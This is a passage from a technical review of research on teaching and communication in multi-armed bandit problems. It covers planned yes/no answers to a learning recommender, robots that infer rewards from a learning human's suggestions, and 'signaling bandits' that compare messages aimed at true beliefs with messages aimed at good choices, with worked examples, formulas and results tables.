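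Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with messages as the actions and the user's task as the hidden parameter. They have not tested this, but they expect such a chatbot would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on completing a task it does not fully know at the start.

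## Answering a learner's queries so that it learns faster

A learner that can ask questions does not have to wait for an informative demonstration. *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems* (Peltola, Celikok and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that asks about one arm at a time, as a recommendation system does when it shows an item and waits for a reaction. The final version appeared in 2019 as *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*.

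In each round, the learner picks an arm and the informed agent (the "user" or "teacher") answers yes or no. The learner earns the arm's reward but sees only the answer. As in the mushroom problem, each arm has a list of features x and a value w·x, and only the informed agent knows w. A logistic curve converts this value into the probability that the reward is 1 rather than 0.

An honest informed agent passes on the reward, so it answers yes 60% of the time about an arm that gives a reward 60% of the time. A literal learner treats every answer as this kind of report. It keeps a probability distribution over w and picks arms by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a random w from the distribution and asking about the arm that would be best if that w were correct.

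An informed agent that knows this rule can sometimes help more by giving a false answer. In an example from the paper, ten arms lie evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1. Rewards have a lower peak near 0.2 and a higher one near 0.8. The learner first asks about the sixth arm, which lies between the peaks and gives a reward only 6% of the time. An honest answer would almost certainly be no. But if the informed agent cares only about the next query, its best answer is yes, because the learner will then be more likely to ask about an arm near the higher peak.

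### The informed agent's planning problem

Peltola and colleagues describe the informed agent's task as a Markov decision process. In such a process, a player observes a state, takes an action and earns a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action.

| Part of the problem | What it is here |
|---|---|
| State | All queries and answers so far, ending with the current query |
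| Action | The answer, yes or no |
| Transition | The learner updates its beliefs with the answer, then picks the next arm |
| Reward | The value w·x of the arm the learner picks |

The state has to include the past answers because the learner's next query depends on all of them. The informed agent can calculate how likely each query is to come next, but it can't predict which one will because Thompson sampling is random.

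The informed agent plans T queries ahead. This planning horizon is separate from the number of rounds left. In the paper's simulations, for example, the learner makes 30 queries, while the informed agent looks at most four ahead. Let Q(h, y) be the expected total value of the next T arms if the informed agent gives answer y after history h and answers as well as possible from then on. It chooses its answer according to

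P(y | h, w) ∝ exp[β·Q(h, y)].

As in the Rational Speech Acts equations, β measures how reliably the informed agent chooses the better option.

### Looking one query ahead, or several

With T = 1, only the next arm matters. Let x̄_yes be the average features of the next arm after a yes, weighting each arm by the probability that the learner will pick it, and let x̄_no be the same average after a no. The informed agent then says yes with probability

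P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp[−β·w·(x̄_yes − x̄_no)]).

The current arm's reward does not appear in this formula because the learner has already picked that arm, and neither answer can change that reward. The informed agent answers according to which of two possible next states it prefers for the learner.

An informed agent that looks one query ahead (T = 1) has no reason to prefer either answer when both would lead the learner to the same next arm. Suppose a greedy literal learner has heard yes to two of three questions about arm A and four of nine about arm B, the better arm, and now asks about A again. A no would lower A's average to 2/4, still above B's 4/9, so the learner would return to A whatever the answer. A second no would lower it to 2/5 and make the learner switch to B. An informed agent that looks two queries ahead therefore says no both times, while one with T = 1 answers the first query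 at random.

Planning further ahead quickly requires much more computation. With 100 arms and T = 4, each first answer can be followed by 100 million different sequences of queries. Peltola and colleagues avoid most of this computation by replacing the possible next arms with a single "virtual arm" that has their average features. This leaves only eight sequences of later answers to check for each first answer.

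In this model, the informed agent incurs no penalty for changing an answer. Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Teaching for Federated Multi-armed Bandits*, study a case where it does. A central server alters the rewards that several literal learners see, to lead them to the arm that is best for the whole group. The server must first find out which arm that is, and it incurs a penalty for every alteration. The learners pursue their own rewards, so they do not share a goal with the server, unlike the learner and informed agent in Peltola and colleagues' model. Still, both the regret and the total penalty can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so doubling the length of the game adds only a roughly constant amount to each.

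### A learner that expects planned answers

A literal learner misreads a planned answer. When it hears yes about the sixth arm in the earlier example, it records a success for an arm that almost never pays. Peltola and colleagues' pragmatic learner instead uses the informed agent's choice rule as the likelihood in Bayes' theorem:

P(w | h, y) ∝ P(y | h, w)·P(w | h).

The learner evaluates the likelihood by simulating how a literal learner would react to each answer. The informed agent plans for a literal learner even when its actual partner is pragmatic, as in the Rational Speech Acts chain.

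*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) proves a similar advantage in a non-bandit setting, where an informed agent chooses examples and the learner adjusts its parameters in small steps. Under mild assumptions, a learner that considers the agent's intentions learns faster than one that does not.

### Two arms

An example with two arms shows the difference between the two kinds of learner most clearly. Suppose the learner knows that one arm has an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.4, but not which is which. It asks about arm A.

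If the answers are honest, a yes makes it 60% likely that A is the better arm, and a no makes it 60% likely that B is. A greedy literal learner would therefore ask about A again after a yes and about B after a no. An informed agent that looks one query ahead can choose its answer to send the learner to the better arm. The two arms differ by 0.2 in value, so with β = 20 the agent gives the answer that leads to the better arm with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%.

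A pragmatic learner that knows this is 98% sure which arm is better after one answer. A literal learner that receives honest answers would need about 48 on average to be equally sure, even if it knew the two possible average rewards. Normally it wouldn't know them, and would have to estimate each arm's average separately by asking about both arms repeatedly.

The single answer is this informative only if the informed agent plans well. With β = 5, the agent gives the right answer 73% of the time, and with β = 0 it answers at random.

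The answer must also strongly affect which arm the learner asks about next. Under Thompson sampling, the learner in this example would ask about A next with probability 0.6 after a yes and 0.4 after a no. The two answers would then differ by only 0.04 in the expected value of the next arm, and an informed agent with β = 20 would give the better answer only 69% of the time.

Finally, the learner's model of the informed agent must be correct. Suppose A is the better arm and the informed agent is honest. The agent will say no 40% of the time, because A gives no reward that often. After a no, a pragmatic learner that expects planned answers from an agent with β = 20 would be 98% sure that B is better. A literal learner would be only 60% sure and could correct the mistake more easily.

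### Allowing for both kinds of informed agent

To reduce this risk, Peltola and colleagues give the learner a mixture model:

P(y) = α·P_planned(y) + (1 − α)·P_honest(y).

The learner initially treats every value of α between 0 and 1 as equally likely and updates its estimate as answers arrive. If α were fixed at 1/2 in the two-arm example, a "no" about A would make the learner 79% sure that B is better, compared with 60% for the literal learner and 98% for the pragmatic learner.

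The mixture covers only informed agents who are honest or who plan helpfully. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) also considers experts who are ineffective or compromised. In one version of the problem, the learner chooses in each round whether to update its beliefs with its own result or the expert's result from the same round, picking whichever it expects to reveal more about which arm is best. The researchers propose ways for the learner to infer when to trust the expert, which matters because the expert's results help only if they come from good choices.

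### Simulated word searches

Peltola and colleagues tested these combinations on a simulated search for a word. In each of 100 trials, they drew 100 words at random as the arms and chose one as the target. Each word had ten numerical features derived from its use in news articles. The closer a word's features were to the target's, the more likely it was to give a reward. In the main setting, the target gave a reward about 98% of the time and an unrelated word about 2%. In an easier setting, an unrelated word gave a reward about 12% of the time, so more of the arms gave good rewards.

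The informed agent looked one query ahead, with β = 20. The main results were:

| Informed agent | Learner's assumption about it | Total reward over 30 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Baseline |
| Planning | Honest | Slightly above the baseline in the main setting |
| Planning | Planning | Clearly above the baseline |
| Honest | Planning | Far below the baseline |
| Honest or planning | Mixture | Close to the result with the correct assumption |

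Most of the benefit therefore came from how the learner interpreted the answers, since planning did little to help a learner that took them literally. The mixture lost little performance with either kind of informed agent, so it is the safer choice for a learner that does not know which kind it is working with. The results were similar with 500 arms and on two other datasets, which describe wines and leaves.

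Total reward rose as the planning horizon increased from one query to four, especially between two and three. Less reliable planning hurt performance, and at β = 5 the poor answers noticeably slowed the learner.

However, whenever the researchers changed β or the planning horizon, they changed it both for the informed agent and in the learner's model. The simulations therefore do not show what happens when a learner correctly expects planning but overestimates how well, or how far ahead, the informed agent plans, a mistake that seems likely with people.

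The method also works for a learner that classifies items instead of searching for the best one. In a separate test, the learner could query any of 2,000 wines, each labeled as above or below a quality threshold. The informed agent chose its labels to improve the learner's accuracy after the next update. With about 20 labels chosen this way, the learner was nearly as accurate as one trained on all 2,000 wines.

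### Do people plan their answers?

Peltola and colleagues also ran a small study with ten university students and researchers. Each participant saw a target word and answered yes or no when the learner asked whether other words were relevant to it. They had 15 questions in which to help the learner find the target as quickly as possible. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) compares the task to Twenty Questions. Each of 20 words served once as the target with each of two learners, so a participant answered 600 questions, not counting practice rounds. One learner was literal and the other used the mixture model with T = 1. Participants did not know which one they were playing with. Everyone received a movie ticket, and a second one if they helped the learner find the target quickly enough.

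The learner with the mixture model earned more on average, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01). Before the game, the researchers had also asked participants to rate how relevant the words were to one another. The learner did worse with answers generated from these ratings than with the participants' live answers. This suggests that people changed their answers during the game to help the learner.

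The improvement does not show that participants planned in the way the model assumes. Peltola and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it came from participants having a useful mental model of the learner. They had also replaced Thompson sampling with a less random rule for choosing questions, which may have made the learner easier to predict. The ten participants were from a university and may understand such a system better than its usual users would.

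Evidence from recommendation systems also suggests that people answer strategically. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen and Ilyas (2024) built a music player and studied how people's reactions to songs changed with their incentives and what they knew about the recommendation algorithm. In a later survey, nearly half the participants said they adapted their behaviour to recommendation systems in everyday life. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar recommendations, and a learner that takes feedback literally would treat this as dislike.

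Peltola and colleagues' informed agent assumes that the learner will record each answer as a reward, but other experiments raise doubts about whether people expect this. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* compares this kind of assumption with another, that the learner will understand feedback as a comment on what it has just done. In two experiments with a virtual animal-training task, people's feedback fitted the second assumption better. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later contrasted the same two explanations in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. If people answer questions about arms the same way, a learner should interpret their answers more as comments on the current arm than as attempts to steer the next query.

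### What a planned answer communicates

With T = 1, a planned answer indicates which of two possible next arms is better, but it is a poor report of the current arm's reward. Suppose B is the better arm in the two-arm example, and the informed agent always says no about A and yes about B. A literal learner will choose the right arm, but it will come to believe that A almost never gives a reward and B almost always does, when their true averages are 0.4 and 0.6.

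This matters if the learner later uses its estimates for a decision the informed agent did not foresee. If a third arm with a known average of 0.8 became available, the literal learner would stay with B and earn 0.2 less per round on average. The mushroom guide who overstates the value of spots creates the same risk with words.

A pragmatic learner avoids the false estimates, but it still can't tell from planned answers how large the arms' rewards are. In the simulations, every arm's feature list includes a constant 1, whose weight in w sets the general level of the rewards. Both x̄_yes and x̄_no include this constant, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The learner can therefore find out that B is better than A without learning whether either arm is worth pulling, whereas an honest answer contains some information about that.

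Peltola and colleagues measured how often the learner ranked a random pair of arms correctly, as well as how much reward it earned. Planned answers improved the ranking score when the learner expected them. But the score depends only on the order of the arms, so it would not reveal an error in the learner's estimate of their overall reward level.

### Choosing the question too

A yes-or-no answer can convey at most one bit of information, enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities, however well the informed agent plans. In the two-arm example, an honest answer conveys about 0.03 bits about which arm is better, and a planned answer with β = 20 conveys about 0.87. But if 100 arms were equally likely to be the best, the learner would still need at least seven answers to be certain of finding it.

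A more direct answer removes this limit. In *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026), the learner can ask an oracle, in up to k rounds, which arm gives the highest reward in that round. It then pulls that arm and sees the reward. The oracle's answer is correct for that round, but the arm it names may not be the best on average. For example, if two arms independently give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and 0 otherwise, the worse arm gives the higher reward in 16% of rounds.

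The informed agent can also choose the question. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies a robot that learns a reward function by comparing pairs of movements. The problem is not a bandit problem, but the rewards are linear in known features. In the usual approach, the learner chooses a pair and asks which movement is better. Since it does not know the answer in advance, it gains at most one bit on average. An informed agent that knows the answer can choose a pair that rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which gives the learner two bits. In simulations, when the informed agent knew exactly what the learner believed, the learner needed about half as many rounds as one that chose its own questions.

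This advantage shrank when four informed agents took turns without seeing one another's lessons, because they wasted rounds teaching things the learner already knew. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore let the learner send back a pair of movements to show what it had learned. One version of the learner summarised its average belief. The other chose the pair that would best correct the informed agent's outdated idea of what the learner believed, which recovered more of the lost advantage.

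The researchers then asked 101 people to take turns with a simulated partner to teach the learner. The final estimate of the rewards was best when the learner sent corrections. But in the rounds taught by people, corrections reduced regret more than sending nothing and did no better than summaries. Some of the improvement in the final estimate may therefore have come from the simulated partner, which could use the corrections exactly as the researchers intended.

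## Informing a robot while still learning the rewards

Peltola and colleagues' informed agent knows from the start which word it wants the learner to find, but people often learn what they like only by trying it. In *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026), Lawrence Chan recalls finding it odd that assistance games assume a human who already knows the reward function, since it is hard for people to predict whether they will like durian before they taste it.

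Chan and colleagues therefore study a human who learns the rewards during play, helped by a robot that never sees them. Each round has three steps:

1. The human suggests an arm, based on all the pulls and rewards so far.
2. The robot pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what reward it gave.

After each pull, the human (the informed agent) sees another reward that the robot (the learner) must infer from later suggestions. A suggestion does not itself reduce the reward, because the robot does not have to follow it.

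By following every suggestion, the robot can always do as well as the human would alone. At best, the pair can match a single player who sees the rewards and plays optimally, because the robot has no other source of information about the arms.

### Counting the suggestions

Helping is easy if the human already knows the best arm and only sometimes names another by mistake. The robot can count the suggestions and pull the arm with the highest count. Suppose the human suggests the best arm with probability f* in every round and each other arm i with a smaller probability fᵢ. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret, however long the game lasts, is at most the sum over the other arms of

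(μ* − μᵢ)/(√f* − √fᵢ)².

If two arms average 0.6 and 0.4 and the human names the better one 90% of the time, this limit is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the human names it only 60% of the time, the limit rises to about 9.9, because the wrong arm may lead the count for longer. A player who has to learn without the human's help has no such limit, because whatever rule the player uses, there are some arms on which regret keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

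A human who is still learning may favour the wrong arm. Chan and colleagues consider one who most often suggests the arm with the highest average reward so far. After a few bad results from the best arm, such a human may rarely suggest it again. The robot can correct this by pulling every arm from time to time, whatever the human suggests, and otherwise pulling the arm the human has suggested most often. These exploratory pulls must never stop, but they must become rarer. For example, the robot could explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, taking the arms in turn, which amounts to 1% of the first 10,000 rounds and 0.1% of the first million.

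As results accumulate, the human's observed averages approach the true ones. The human then suggests the best arm most often, and that arm eventually has the highest count in the robot's tally. The average regret per round therefore approaches zero, which bandit theorists call consistency. The robot achieves this by making sure that the human sees enough results from each arm, even though it never sees the rewards itself.

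Without the exploratory pulls, the robot can get stuck on a bad arm. In Foster and Rakhlin's two-armed bandit, a greedy human who gets 0 from the first trial of the better arm will suggest the other arm from then on. If the robot breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion, it will follow the human's suggestions, and the human and robot will never return to the better arm.

A greedy human would get stuck on these arms even without a robot, but the robot can also prevent a human from finding the better arm when they would have found it alone. Suppose the human suggests a random arm one time in ten. Alone, this human would keep trying the better arm occasionally and eventually learn its value. The robot treats the rare suggestions of that arm as mistakes and will probably keep pulling the other one, so the human never sees the results that would show which arm is better.

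Counting suggestions works when the human already knows the best arm, because the human's mistakes are then independent and correct suggestions eventually outnumber them. When the human is still learning, the same misleading record can produce the same wrong suggestion round after round, so the mistakes are not independent.

### Win-stay-lose-shift

A human who plays well alone is not necessarily the best partner for the robot. Suppose every reward is 1 or 0 and the human follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift. The human suggests the same arm again if the last pull gave 1, and one of the other arms at random if it gave 0.

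This rule does badly on its own because it ignores everything except the last result. If two arms give a reward 60% and 40% of the time, the player leaves the better arm after 40% of its pulls and the worse arm after 60%. In the long run, the player therefore spends 40% of all pulls on the worse arm. Compared with always pulling the better arm, this loses an average of 0.08 rewards a round for as long as the game lasts, or about 80 in 1,000 rounds.

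But a robot that knows the rule can work out every reward. If the human suggests the arm that the robot has just pulled, the pull gave 1. If the human suggests any other arm, it gave 0. Here is an invented game with three arms:

| Round | Human suggests | Robot infers | Robot pulls | Reward (only the human sees it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | Nothing yet | C | 0 |
| 2 | A | C gave 0 | A | 1 |
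| 3 | A | A gave 1 | B | 1 |
| 4 | B | B gave 1 | A | 0 |
| 5 | C | A gave 0 | B | 1 |

In round 5, the human suggests C, although C failed the only time the robot pulled it. A literal learner would pull C, but this robot takes the suggestion as a report that A has just failed. Its record is now one success in two pulls of A, one in one pull of B, and none in one pull of C, as it would be if the robot had seen the rewards itself.

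The robot can apply any bandit rule to this record, including the best one. Chan and colleagues use this to prove that a human who follows win-stay-lose-shift, paired with a suitable robot, can match the regret of an optimal single player. The robot never learns the reward of the final pull, but it has no decisions left to make.

A greedy human would reveal much less. If A has succeeded in eight of ten pulls and B in one of five, a greedy human suggests A again whether the next pull of A succeeds or fails. The suggestion is a good choice of arm, but the robot cannot infer from it whether that pull succeeded.

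Chan and colleagues note that the human could ignore sensible bandit rules and always suggest one particular arm after a success and another after a failure. This would work just as well, provided the robot knows the code. Either way, the robot learns only whether the pull succeeded, which is complete information about the reward when rewards are 1 or 0. If a pull could bring in anything from 0 to 20 cans, the robot could not learn the exact number from one suggestion among three arms.

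### How much the suggestions must reveal

Chan and colleagues also calculate the minimum information the suggestions must contain for the robot to choose well. Let N be the number of arms, each equally likely to be the best, and let f be the probability that the robot pulls the wrong arm in a given round. The uncertainty about the best arm is initially log₂ N bits.

Now suppose that someone knows which arm the robot pulled and wants to identify the best one. Finding out whether the robot was right takes at most 1 bit. If it was wrong, which happens with probability f, choosing among the other N − 1 arms takes at most log(N − 1) bits more. The robot's pull therefore leaves an average uncertainty of at most

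1 + f·log(N − 1).

The robot bases its pull on the human's suggestions, so the suggestions cannot leave more uncertainty than the pull does. The information I that they contain about the best arm is the initial uncertainty minus what remains:

I ≥ log N − 1 − f·log(N − 1) ≥ (1 − f)·log N − 1.

The limit on the remaining uncertainty is called Fano's inequality. With four arms, log N is 2 and the bound becomes 1 − 2f, so a robot that is wrong 10% of the time needs at least 0.8 bits. With two arms, the bound is −f, which always holds because information is never negative.

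The bound is loose because it allows a full bit for finding out whether the robot was right. If the robot is wrong only 10% of the time, this takes just 0.47 bits on average. Using the exact figure gives a higher minimum, which is informative even for two arms:

| Probability of a wrong pull | Four arms: paper's bound | Four arms: exact figure | Two arms: exact figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
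| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.37 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

The human can learn which arm is best only from the rewards, so the suggestions must convey enough of what the human has seen to identify that arm. The robot must also keep trying every arm, because even a clear code cannot convey rewards the human has not seen. Chan and colleagues conclude that a robot that always pulls whichever arm seems best so far cannot match the logarithmic growth in regret that a good single player achieves.

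### Fifty rounds with simulated humans

To test these results in short games, Chan and colleagues simulated 50 rounds with four arms, drawing each arm's success rate at random between 0 and 1. The robot's best policy is hard to calculate because the robot has to track what the human might believe about every arm, so they trained a neural network by trial and error instead. The simulated rewards guided the training, but the network's only inputs were its own last pull and the human's latest suggestion.

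Win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5 with the trained robot. The best unassisted policy had a regret of 3.2. That policy was the Gittins index, which is optimal for a single player in endless play with discounted rewards.

The researchers also tried three other rules for the human. The ε-greedy human suggests a random arm 10% of the time. Thompson sampling is the rule that Peltola and colleagues' learner uses to choose its queries. The upper credible limit rule favours uncertain arms and adds some randomness, and researchers use it to model how people play bandits. The table shows how much reward the robot added compared with the human playing alone, depending on what the robot assumed:

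| Human's actual rule | Robot assumes the correct rule | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Robot assumes the human knows the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | −1.97 |
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Upper credible limit | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

The robot could have guaranteed a change of zero by following every suggestion, so each negative number means it did harm. Even with the correct model, it did slightly worse than the Gittins index alone, because training found only an approximately optimal policy.

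The robot did harm in all but one case when it assumed that the human already knew the rewards. A wrong model of how the human learns could also do harm. For example, the ε-greedy human benefited only from a robot with the correct model. But a robot trained to help the ε-greedy human also helped the other three imperfect learners, so some wrong models are much safer than others.

In a separate test, Chan and colleagues compared how much probability an observer gave to the true success rates after seeing the human make five choices, under different assumptions about the human. When the observer wrongly assumed that the human knew the rewards, its estimate was on average worse than its starting belief for three of the five rules, because it treated early exploration as evidence of what the human preferred.

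The researchers also measured how much information the human's choices contained about the best arm after five rounds. Across a dozen policies, those with more informative choices tended to have lower assisted regret (a correlation of −0.82). Thompson sampling works well for a single player, but its random choices are hard to interpret, which may explain why the robot improved its performance so little. Most of the dozen policies were versions of the same two rules with different amounts of randomness, so the correlation may mainly reflect how predictable the human was.

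Later work studies an observer who only watches the player's pulls. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) notes that an observer can rank the arms by how often a player pulls them, but finds that estimating their average rewards is much harder. The overall level of the rewards stays hidden, as it does with Peltola and colleagues' planned answers. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) drops the assumption that the observer knows the player's exact rule. It requires only that the rule belong to a broad family of randomised rules whose average regret approaches zero. It estimates what the player believes about the rewards instead of their true values. The family excludes win-stay-lose-shift, whose average regret never approaches zero.

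### When the human's own pulls count

Win-stay-lose-shift works so well because the robot can use a suggestion as information without following it. Chan and colleagues also study two versions in which the human's choice always takes effect. In the first, the human and the robot take turns pulling arms. In the second, the robot decides before each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the human pull one.

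In both versions, a human who uses win-stay-lose-shift has to give up reward to report a failure. With arms that average 0.6 and 0.4, the better arm fails 40% of the time, and after each failure the human would pull the worse arm, losing 0.2 on average. A purely communicative rule therefore no longer makes sense, although the robot still reduced the regret of the win-stay-lose-shift, ε-greedy and upper credible limit rules. In the turn-taking version, the human also has to keep acting late in the game, when the pair may already have found the best arm and have little use for another report.

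When the robot can choose who acts, it learns nothing about the rewards from its own pulls, and it learns from the human's pulls only by giving up its turn. The policies that the researchers found generally have three stages:

- **Explore.** The robot pulls the arms about equally often, so that the human can see what they yield.
- **Observe.** The robot lets the human pull and watches which arm the human prefers.
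- **Exploit.** The robot pulls that arm for the remaining rounds.

The robot thus gives up reward early on to inform the human, so that it can learn from the human's later choices. A robot that assumes the human already knows the rewards skips this exploration stage. Exploring early also suits a finite horizon, since the earlier a result comes, the more choices it can improve. Chan and colleagues observed this pattern in the trained policies but did not prove it optimal.

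### Chan's later criticism and an experiment with people

The original paper acknowledges that its "humans" are simple bandit rules and that the state of the world never changes. In a 2026 retrospective, Chan is more critical and suggests the setting may be too simple to be interesting. Chan thinks even a simple application to real human data would have been worth more than several of the theorems. The project began with a more general model, and Chan writes that narrowing it to bandits removed most of what made it interesting.

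Chan also thinks that no one in AI safety has really built on the work, mainly because models like this are too hard to apply to large systems. However, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to humans who avoid risk, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites the work.

Two of Chan's co-authors had already worked on an experiment with people. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ravi Pandya and colleagues reversed the roles, so that a program made suggestions and a human chose the pulls. They recruited 52 people online to play six simulated slot machines, with 30 pulls per game and payoffs from 0 to 4. Before each pull, participants said which machine they wanted, saw the program's suggestion and then chose freely. Each person played alone and with four programs. Neither the people nor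 the programs knew the rewards in advance, so the experiment tests how suggestions affect a person who is learning, but not whether people can inform a robot.

Alone, people had an average regret of 23. The four programs, also playing alone, had the following regrets:

| Program | Regret alone |
|---|---|
| UCB with a bonus for exploration that shrinks to zero by the last pull | 22 |
| Standard UCB | 23 |
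| Greedy, with 10% random choices | 36 |
| Greedy, with 90% random choices | 40 |

People and the first program did better together than either did alone. People also had about 6 points less regret with this program than with standard UCB, although the two programs differed by only 1 point when run alone. The mostly greedy program did 13 points worse than standard UCB when run alone, yet people did about equally well with either. As in Chan and colleagues' simulations, how well a program did alone was a poor guide to how well it did in a team.

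Participants immediately switched to the suggested machine only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game, but the suggestions influenced their later choices. People took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose a machine that the best program would have suggested when they played alone, and fewer than two when they saw its suggestions. A program that measured only whether people followed its suggestions immediately would therefore miss most of the suggestions' effect.

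Pandya and colleagues also divided the participants by how they explored when playing alone. Of the 21 who explored at first and then settled on one or two machines, 57% did best with the UCB program whose exploration bonus shrinks, and the group's average regret with that program was 16. Of the 31 who kept exploring at a steady rate, only 16% did best with that program, and 39% did best with the mostly greedy one. The match between people and programs is tentative, because the researchers sorted people by hand and a single game of 30 pulls depends heavily on luck. But the two patterns of exploration suggest that a robot with one fixed model of how people learn would be wrong about many of them.

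## True beliefs or good choices: signaling bandits

The human in Chan and colleagues' model can only name an arm, whereas the mushroom guide can state the value of a feature. Such a statement may be true but useless, or false but useful. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of problem as the "signaling bandit". The paper compares informed agents that want the learner to believe the truth with those that want the learner to choose well. It uses coloured shapes instead of mushrooms, with the same feature values.

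### Why reference games cannot separate the two aims

The signaling bandit builds on a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A speaker who knows the state of the world sends a message to a listener, who then picks an action. Only one action, the correct one, earns a reward. Reference games, in which a listener tries to pick the object a speaker has in mind, have the same structure.

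In such a game, a listener who knows the state of the world also knows the correct action. A message that makes the listener more likely to believe the truth therefore makes it more likely to act correctly, and an observer cannot tell whether the speaker wanted the listener to have true beliefs or to make good choices.

Sumers and colleagues demonstrate this with a reference game built from features. Being green or a circle adds 100 points, and being blue or a square subtracts 100. The learner chooses among a green circle worth 200, a green square worth 0, and a blue circle worth 0. The informed agent can name any one feature and say it is worth 100. "Green is 100" and "circle is 100" are true, and either one leaves the learner choosing evenly between the green circle and one other object. The two false messages lead the learner away from the green circle. An agent that wants the learner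 to have true beliefs therefore sends the same messages as an agent that wants it to make good choices, and the learner earns 100 points on average with either.

In the full game, every option has its own value and the informed agent can describe only one feature. It picks from 30 statements, each assigning one of five values (−2 to 2) to one of the six features. Only six of the statements are true. A statement can now be true but useless, like "green is +2" in a patch with no green mushrooms, or false but helpful, like "spots are +2" when the learner's best option is spotted.

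### Three informed agents

The learner in these simulations is literal. It accepts the stated value and treats every other feature as worth 0 on average, because it considers all five values equally likely. This gives it an estimated reward R̂ for each mushroom a after message u. It then chooses with probability

π(a | u) ∝ exp[3·R̂(a, u)].

This softmax rule has the same form as the informed agent's rule in the Rational Speech Acts equations. With β = 3, the learner sometimes picks a mushroom with a lower estimate.

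The three informed agents score a message as follows, where L₀ is the literal learner's belief, w the true feature values and a* the best mushroom in the patch:

Belief-oriented: U(u) = ln L₀(w | u)

Action-oriented: U(u) = ln π(a* | u)

Combined: U(u) = Σ π(a | u)·R(a, w), summed over the mushrooms in the patch

The belief-oriented agent comes from the standard Rational Speech Acts framework. The action-oriented agent picks the best mushroom and tries to get the learner to take it. The combined agent tries to give the learner beliefs that will lead the learner to the highest average reward across all the mushrooms it might pick.

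Suppose the patch holds a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a solid red one worth 0 and a striped blue one worth −3. Five of the 30 messages have these effects:

| Message | True? | Probability of the best pick | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green is +2 | Yes | 0.333 | −0.67 |
| Blue is −2 | Yes | 0.499 | 0.50 |
| Solid is −2 | No | 0.499 | −1.00 |
| Spots are +1 | Yes | 0.909 | 0.77 |
| Spots are +2 | No | 0.995 | 0.99 |

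The belief-oriented agent sends only true messages, and it is equally likely to send any of them because each gives the value of one of the six features. It is as likely to talk about green, even though none of the available options is green, as about spots.

The action-oriented agent considers "blue is −2" and "solid is −2" equally good, because each makes the learner avoid one of the two inferior mushrooms. But after "solid is −2", the learner is as likely to take the mushroom worth −3 as the one worth 1. The combined agent prefers "blue is −2" by 1.5 points.

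The combined agent places no value on truth for its own sake, despite its name. In this patch, it prefers the false message "spots are +2" to all others.

### Why exaggeration pays, and what it costs later

The reason for exaggerating is clearest with two mushrooms that differ only in pattern, one spotted and one solid. The spotted one is worth one point more. If the guide truthfully says that spots are worth 1, the learner picks the spotted mushroom with probability

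e³/(e³ + 1) = 0.953.

If the guide says that spots are worth 2, the probability rises to e⁶/(e⁶ + 1) = 0.998. The exaggeration therefore gains 0.045 points on average, and an agent that cares only about this choice will prefer it.

Exaggeration works here because the learner does not always choose the mushroom with the highest estimated value. If it did, it would pick the spotted mushroom after either message, and the guide would gain nothing by overstating that mushroom's value.

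The false value can lead to worse choices later, when the learner must weigh spots against other features. Suppose the learner has since discovered that blue is worth −2 and must choose between a spotted blue mushroom, worth −1, and a solid red one, worth 0. If it believes that spots are worth 1, it picks the red mushroom with probability 0.953 and loses 0.05 points on average. If it believes that spots are worth 2, both mushrooms look equally good, so it chooses at random and loses 0.5 points on average. The extra loss from one such choice cancels the gain from about ten easy choices.

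The damage depends on what else the learner knows. If it had heard only about spots, it would probably take the spotted blue mushroom after either message, so the true message would mislead it almost as badly. Across all possible patches of three, such a learner earns slightly more on average from "spots are +2" (0.64) than from "spots are +1" (0.56).

Other false messages are harmful even to a learner with no other information. In the patch with two red mushrooms and a blue one, the false message "red is +2" works as well as "blue is −2", since both lead the learner to avoid the blue one. But over all patches, a learner that believes "blue is −2" averages 0.96 points, while one that believes "red is +2" averages 0, no better than choosing at random.

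### How the three agents perform

Sumers and colleagues ran the three agents on all 84 patches of three different mushrooms. Each agent chose its messages somewhat randomly, with β = 3 for the first two agents and β = 2 for the combined one. For comparison, a learner that picks at random averages 0 points, and one that always picks the best mushroom averages 1.75.

| Informed agent | True messages | Best mushroom picked | Reward in this patch | Reward across all patches |
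|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-oriented | 100% | 49.9% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Action-oriented | 33% | 77.2% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Combined | 36% | 74.2% | 1.28 | 0.522 |

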